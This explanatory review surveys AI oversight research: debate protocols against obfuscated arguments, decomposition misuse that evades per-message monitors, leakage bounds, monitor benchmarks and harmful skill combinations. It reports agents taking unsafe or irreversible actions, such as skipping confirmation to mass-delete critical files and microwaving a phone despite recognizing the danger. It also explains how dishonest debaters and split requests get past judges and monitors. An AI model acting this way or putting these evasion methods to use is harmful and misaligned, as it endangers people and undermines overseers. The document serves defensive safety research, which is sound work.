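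They had no solution for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which at least one step is wrong and both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake is. Suppose the debaters are arguing about whether a very large number is prime, and a fast test has shown that it is not, without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. At least one of these claims must be false, but to say which one, the honest debater would have to find a factor, which may be practically impossible.

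Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but in the physics debates they could not distinguish the bad arguments from good ones. They describe a general way to construct such arguments. The dishonest debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim with another chosen the same way, and so on. Eventually the argument is likely to rest on a false claim, but the debater does not know which one it is.

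Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10/100 = 10% chance of finding the flaw. If the judge began by thinking that the argument was equally likely to be sound or to have one flaw, ten successful checks reduce the chance of a flaw only from 50% to

0.9 / (1 + 0.9) = 47%.

Finding a flaw is easier if the conclusion fails only when many steps are wrong. With ten flaws among the 100 steps, the judge has a 67% chance of finding at least one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument if it is short enough to search or would survive a few mistakes. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

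Having the honest debater give a probability for each step does not help. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 37%. In some of the physics arguments, the judge would have had to be at least 99% sure about individual steps to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

Obfuscated arguments differ from the leak and the easy tests because one of their steps is bad. If an argument needs all its steps, it is sound exactly when every step is sound, so a compositional rule gives the right verdict when the steps are judged correctly. But a judge can give a sound argument and an obfuscated one the same scores, such as 0.99 for every step, and then the judge can't tell them apart with any rule for combining the scores.

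### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the debaters write out the whole argument, but then they can no longer concentrate on a small part of it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) let the debaters keep concentrating on a small part but give them different jobs. The prover, Alice, defends an answer. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each of her claims is to be true, and does not have to find her mistake.

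The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the original claim is true.
2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob estimates how likely every combination of true and false answers to the smaller claims is. If these estimates conflict with his earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains on average. If they conflict in the other direction, she loses.
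4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with it.
5. In the last round, a human judge checks a claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from the verdict, and in which direction.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. She also receives a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 steps in ten groups of ten, and exactly one step is wrong. Bob knows this but has no idea which step it is. He gives the conclusion a probability of 0%, each group 90% and each step 99%. These numbers are consistent, because he also says that exactly one group contains the flaw. If Alice picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. On average she gains

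0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

To gain anything, she would have to know more than Bob about where the flaw is.

But suppose Alice is honest and all 100 steps are correct. If Bob gives the same estimates as before, his 0% for the conclusion is as wrong as it can be, but his estimate for each step is off by only 0.01, so he loses only 0.01 when Alice challenges one. The protocol has to penalize Bob more for this lie than for telling the truth.

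Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this by raising the stakes in each round, and by requiring arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being answered wrongly, the larger claim has at most a chance ρ × ε of coming out wrong. Two examples show the difference:

- If a claim needs all ten of its parts, ρ is 10. Mistakes that never occur together add up, just as risks do, so ten chances of 1% can make a total of 10%.
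- Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. This could happen for certain if each of the 40 had a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round and reach 1 in the last round. In the 100-step example, Alice's starting reward is 1/ρ³, and Bob loses 0.01 if he lies. If the designers assume that ρ is 4, he loses 1/64, or about 0.016, by giving honest estimates, so he lies. If they use the correct value of 10, he loses only 0.001 by being honest, so he tells the truth.

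### What the guarantee covers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for debates with d levels of division. If Alice can answer all the smaller claims correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

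where η is a margin that gets smaller if Bob uses more computation. In the example, an Alice who always answers correctly can earn 0.001 per debate, and one who is right 70% of the time can earn at most 0.0007 plus the margin. Developers can therefore use her average to see whether training has worked.

Only the first result needs stability. If the only available argument is unstable, Alice may lose even though she is right, but the second result still limits what she can gain by lying. The protocol therefore rejects some true conclusions to avoid rewarding false ones. An earlier version of the paper used a definition of stability that made its main theorem false, and the corrected version uses the definition above.

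The method saves little work on arguments that need every step. Training requires on the order of ρᵈ debates before it gives a useful signal. For the 100 steps, this is 10² = 100 debates, about as many as the checks needed to read the whole argument. If ρ were 4 at both levels, training would require about 16. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in a form that a computer can check, and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

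Bob's work also grows very quickly with the number of claims he must estimate at once. For q claims, his computation is bounded by a term proportional to q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two claims and about 10.7 billion for ten. More importantly, the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to find him in practice, because it constructs his estimates by repeatedly comparing them with the true answers, which nobody has in a real debate. Training would have to produce an equally good Bob some other way.

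The results are also averages over many questions, so they give Alice a reason to answer correctly in general but do not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. They assume that the human verdicts in the last round are reliable, so they do not protect against systematic human mistakes. Debaters might also use their choice of smaller claims to pass on hidden information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the related concern that honest debaters who keep to the task can still disclose information through the transcript that they should not.

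## Harmful goals split into harmless-looking requests

People can deliberately combine steps that each pass inspection, as an AI system does in multi-step reward hacking. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) studies decomposition misuse, in which a user pursues a harmful goal by sending an AI agent a series of requests that achieve it only in combination.

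The office leak would fit the definition if a dishonest employee asked a software assistant for each of the three steps. But the definition does not require every request to be harmless. One request might involve a small fraud that helps bring about a larger one, and such a request affects how easily a monitor can catch the misuse.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt argued in *Adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models* (2024) that testing models one at a time is inadequate, because someone can combine models to produce what none of them would produce alone. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that misused its coding program through many smaller tasks. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav cite this campaign in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) as a sign that the threat is real.

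### How much a series of answers gives away

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, ask how much someone can infer about a forbidden answer from a model's permitted ones, whereas safety tests usually check whether someone can make the model give the forbidden answer itself. They compare this with an older privacy problem. Organisations used to protect people by removing names from a data set, but others could still identify some of them from unusual combinations of the remaining details.

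Suppose someone gives the forbidden answer a probability of p before talking to the model and p′ afterwards. The leakage is

p′ × log(p′ / p).

The ratio p′ / p alone would be misleading because it is the same for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009. Both are ninefold, but only the first leaves the person fairly sure of the answer. Multiplying the ratio by p′ makes the first rise count a hundred times as much as the second.

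Suppose a company is secretly going to close its Leeds branch, and an employee thinks that any of its eight branches is equally likely to close. He asks the company's chatbot whether the branch is in the north, whether it opened before 2000 and whether it has more than 50 staff. Each answer halves the number of possible branches. With logarithms to base 2, the leakage is as follows:

| Answers he has heard | Branches left | Probability of Leeds | Leakage |
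|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Any one | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 × log₂ 2 = 0.25 |
| Any two | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 × log₂ 4 = 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 × log₂ 8 = 3 |

Each of the three answers leaks 0.25 on its own, for a sum of 0.75, but together they leak 3. The other 2.25 comes from interactions, with 0.5 from each of the three pairs and 0.75 from the interaction among all three.

A chatbot that keeps no record of earlier questions can still limit the total. Glukhov and colleagues set a limit ε on the average leakage of a single answer, which has to hold for every question and for everyone whose prior beliefs the company wants to guard against. They prove that k answers then leak at most

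kε + D

on average, where D measures how far the answers depend on each other in ways that the secret does not explain. If the secret fully determines every answer, as in the example, D is zero.

The limit ε has to hold across the whole range of prior beliefs. An employee who has heard nothing learns little from one answer. But for an employee who has already heard the other two, the same answer raises the probability of Leeds from 1/2 to 1 and leaks 1, so ε must be at least 1. The bound is then 3 × 1 = 3, which is exactly what the three answers leak. A reviewer who tested each answer only on employees who had heard nothing would have expected a total of 0.75.

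Judging each answer in isolation can guarantee a limit on the total leak, just as a planner can divide a limit on risk among the steps, but only if each judgment assumes the worst about what the person already knows. That assumption can make the chatbot much less useful. Suppose the company wants 20 answers to leak at most 1 unit in total, so each may leak 0.05 on average. One method that Glukhov and colleagues analyse is to refuse at random. If the worst answer leaks 1 unit, the chatbot may answer only 5% of the time and must otherwise return nothing. An honest employee then gets 5% of the chatbot's normal usefulness on questions handled this way.

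A cleverer method might refuse less often, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any method that keeps to ε limits what an honest person can learn. A Leeds employee who is about to buy a house wants to know the same secret as someone planning to tip off a newspaper, and the chatbot cannot tell one without telling the other. The chatbot can be more useful when honest people want to know something else, or when its answers make people more confident of conclusions they are allowed to reach.

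### What a judge of single messages misses

Kothamasu and colleagues split the 253 harmful tasks in their test collection, DecompBench, into subtasks designed to look benign. They showed these one at a time to three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, and the models rated about 97% of the subtasks benign. This confirms that the design worked, but it does not show how often real misuse would get past the models.

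Pramod and colleagues compared monitors that judge single messages with monitors that are given more than one. They used 1,164 conversations in which an agent complies with a harmful series of requests, and a set of ordinary multi-step tasks for comparison. A language model wrote the agent's messages and invented the results of its actions, so no real system was involved.

Each monitor scores messages from 1 to 10 for suspicion, and a conversation gets the score of its highest-scoring message. The researchers use AUC to measure how well these scores separate harmful conversations from benign ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if three harmful conversations score 9, 7 and 4 and two benign ones score 5 and 2, the harmful one scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the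 AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

A monitor given one of the agent's messages at a time had an AUC of 0.904 and caught 78% of harmful conversations when false alarms were limited to 10% of benign ones. A monitor given the whole conversation so far had an AUC of 0.960 and caught 96% under the same limit. The AUC was also higher with the whole conversation for each of the nine language models that the researchers tried in both roles.

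Isolated judgments probably did so well because the monitor was reading the agent's own messages, and the agent often did something plainly harmful before it reached the final goal. A separate language model found at least one plainly harmful act in 1,059 of the harmful conversations. In 636 of these, the first such act came before the agent turned to the final goal. For example, if the goal is to steal financial records, logging in with somebody else's password is already wrong, and a monitor can recognize that without knowing what comes next.

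The way the researchers made the conversations may also have helped. The model that wrote the agent's messages knew the user's goal, which an agent in real use would not, and sometimes acted on it before the user had asked. Pramod and colleagues had a model that did not know the goal rewrite 50 conversations. This made little difference, but they tried it only with the monitor that sees the whole conversation.

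Isolated judgments did much worse in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025). The monitors in this test read people's questions instead of an agent's actions, and had to separate questions that served a harmful purpose from similar questions that did not. A guard model that judged one question at a time had an AUC of only 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after it was trained on examples of the misuse.

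Brown and colleagues then collected up to 30 of each user's most suspicious questions and had a model judge the user from all of them together. This raised a large language model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, but the trained guard model's only from 0.76 to 0.79. Seeing more of the history helps most when the judge can work out what the questions have in common.

### Raising the alarm at the right time

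An alarm is of little use after the data have been stolen. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to an act that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent carries out the act that achieves the user's goal.

In one conversation, with messages numbered from 0 to 71, the window for a timely alarm runs from message 25, when the agent commits to sending a deceptive email, to message 68, when it passes stolen data to an outsider. An alarm at message 14 is early, because the agent has only drafted the email, and an alarm at message 71 is too late.

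An unsent draft harms nobody, so the window does not start with the draft. This fits Chappell's rule for finding the wrong step, since the agent can still decide not to send the draft.

The table compares four monitors that run on the same language model. The last two columns give the share of harmful conversations in which the first alarm fell inside the window. For the first of these columns, the researchers chose the alarm threshold that worked best on the test conversations. For the second, they set the threshold beforehand from a sample of benign conversations and averaged the results over 500 such samples.

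| What the monitor judges | AUC | Caught | In window, best threshold | In window, threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| The purpose of the tasks, from the whole conversation so far | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| The agent's current action, in light of the conversation so far | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 26% |
| Suspicious passages that another model has picked from the conversation so far | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 36% |

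The monitor that was best at recognizing harmful conversations had the worst timing, and almost all its badly timed alarms were early. This is partly due to how the researchers counted. The monitor also scored the user's messages, and it often raised the alarm at the request just before the agent's first harmful act. If we count only alarms at the agent's messages, its share of well-timed alarms at the best threshold rises from 17% to 41%.

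A company has to set the threshold before it knows how well the monitor will perform, so the last column is more realistic. In that column, the monitor that judged actions in context raised fewer alarms in the window than the monitor that saw single messages. Access to the history helped it recognize harmful conversations, but also made it raise alarms sooner.

Whether an early alarm is a fault depends on what the alarm does. If it shuts down the agent, it can interrupt legitimate work, and whoever reviews it may find nothing wrong yet. The company may want early alarms if they only lead to closer supervision. Of the 21 early alarms the researchers examined, 18 came while the agent was preparing for a harmful act, such as by drafting a deceptive message. Two came at acts that were already harmful, so the label on the conversation was a little late, and one had no good reason behind it.

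*PASTABench* measures timing in cases where the agent is careless rather than malicious. In one, an agent is clearing out files when the system reports that some are marked as critical. The agent then orders a mass deletion and skips the confirmation. The window for stopping it opens with the system's report, the first sign of danger, and closes when the agent is about to do something irreversible.

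The monitors were 16 language models, all released by the end of 2025, which read everything up to the current moment. The best model stopped the agent inside the window and named the right type of risk in 41% of the records, and the average was 28%. On average, the models stopped the agent too early in 47% of the records and too late in fewer than 1%. These early alarms are harder to defend than those Pramod and colleagues examined, because they came before any sign of danger.

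Some models seem to have reacted to alarming words. When the researchers replaced these with neutral ones, the open models largely lost their ability to intervene in time, while the leading closed models kept it. A monitor that depends on alarming words is badly suited to decomposition misuse, where the separate requests may contain none.

### When the agent refuses

Pramod and colleagues also tested what monitors do when the agent behaves well. They copied 548 of the harmful conversations up to the point just before the first harmful act, and had the agent refuse there. With thresholds that gave false alarms on at most 10% of ordinary conversations, the monitors raised the alarm on these shares of the refusals:

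- 28% for the monitor that saw single messages;
- 47% for the monitor that judged the agent's current action in context;
- 95% for the monitor that judged the purpose of all the tasks together.

The last of these gave the refusal an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10. An agent that declines tasks because they look like fraud in effect alerts the monitor to the possible fraud.

These alarms can be defended as correct if the company wants to find people who misuse its agent, because the user really was pursuing something harmful. But if the alarms are meant to stop harmful acts, there is nothing to stop, and they take up a reviewer's time. The three monitors judge different things, and the one that judges the purpose of the requests will flag a harmful plan even if nobody carries it out.

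What the monitor is asked to judge matters even more in prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. In this part of the benchmark, every conversation contained a hidden instruction, and in the benign ones the agent ignored it. The monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks had an AUC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing, because the same suspicious text was present whether or not the agent followed it. The monitor that saw the same history but judged the agent's current action had an AUC of 0.985.

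### The price of reading everything

A 10% false-alarm rate is a bigger problem when harmful conversations are rare than in an experiment where they make up about two thirds of the total. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, then in a million conversations the monitor that sees everything would catch 956 of the 1,000 harmful ones but could raise 99,900 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would then be justified.

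Pramod and colleagues tested their three main monitors on two kinds of misuse. In five of the six cases, a company that wanted a false-alarm rate of at most 2% would have to set the threshold so high that the monitor never raised the alarm, because the monitor gave too many benign conversations the highest possible score.

Rereading the whole conversation at each new message also takes more computation. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, a monitor that reads each message once reads 30 messages, while one that starts from the beginning every time reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465. Letting monitors reason at length before giving a score did not reliably help. For one language model, it multiplied the length of the monitor's output by between 38 and 113 and made the AUC slightly worse.

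Pramod and colleagues call monitoring a form of surveillance, and it becomes more intrusive as the monitored history gets longer. Brown and colleagues' method requires a company to keep people's questions from separate sessions and link those that came from the same person. Almost all of these people will be honest, and some will have asked about medicine, money or the law.

Even a company that accepts these drawbacks sees only its own records and may not know which of them belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if a company cannot link the accounts behind a set of requests, its records can look exactly the same whether one person is combining the answers for a harmful plan or several people are using them separately for harmless ones. No rule for combining judgments of the requests can then tell the two cases apart.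 The same is true of requests to different companies that do not share their records. A company would need other evidence, such as proof of identity or knowledge of what people did with the answers.

### Harmless skills that combine badly

Checking for malicious intent does not catch unintended harm. The office assistant may leak the customer list by accident after three colleagues each make a reasonable request. Skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of task such as analysing a spreadsheet or posting to a website, can combine in a similar way. A company may check each skill before making it available but still miss harm that arises when an agent uses several together.

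*Runaway Reaction* (2026) contains a short proof that checking skills separately is not enough. It defines a skill as a set of capabilities, and the skill's possible actions as every sequence of one or more of those capabilities, with none repeated. Suppose two skills have two capabilities each and none in common. Each skill allows two sequences of one capability and two sequences of two, or four in total. An agent with both skills has four capabilities, which allow 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 sequences, and checking the skills separately covers only eight of them.

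If all 64 sequences are safe, both skills are safe, because the 64 include everything either skill can do alone. But two safe skills don't guarantee that all 64 sequences are safe, because any of the 56 that neither skill can produce alone could be harmful.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examined 211,575 pairs of skills, each of which had passed inspection individually. In 22% of the pairs, the combined capabilities matched a forbidden pattern, typically because one skill could read private data and the other could send data over the internet. These pairs are only candidates for harm, since many people use a spreadsheet tool and a messaging tool on the same computer without leaking anything.

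Checking pairs of skills is not enough to catch harms like the office leak, and checking larger groups takes far more work. With 651 skills, there are 211,575 possible pairs and about 46 million possible groups of three.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) measured how often agents caused harm when given two skills, one for finding targets for an action and one for carrying it out. The average rate of harmful outcomes was 0% with the first skill alone and 1.4% with the second alone. With both, it was 33.6% in one condition and 35.9% in another. At the lower rate, the interaction between the skills accounts for 33.6 − 0 − 1.4 = 32.2 percentage points. Rates differed greatly between models, and one model caused harm more than 90% of the time.

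A harmless skill can also make an agent more likely to act unsafely when it receives a harmful request. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents skills that contained only ordinary instructions for ordinary tasks. They tested five language models on three collections of tasks. On average, the skills raised the success rate on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points. They raised the rate of unsafe behavior on harmful requests by the same amount.

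In one case, someone asked a household agent to microwave a mobile phone. Without skills, it recognized the danger and refused. With instructions for using household appliances, it still recognized the danger but put the phone inside and turned on the microwave.

The experiment shows that the people who write and check a skill cannot judge its safety from the skill alone. Even skills written by experts made agents less safe. When the researchers refined the skills over 100 rounds, using only feedback from harmless tasks, the agents got better at those tasks but took more unsafe actions when given harmful requests. These requests were harmful from the start, so the experiment does not show that harm can arise when nobody asks for it.

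Agents also acted unsafely more often when given skills that matched the request (53% of cases) than when given randomly chosen skills (43%) or unrelated text of the same length (39%). A guard that checked each action before the agent carried it out lowered the rate of unsafe actions by 24 to 46 percentage points, depending on the collection of tasks. With the guard, the agents were still better at harmless tasks than they had been without skills.
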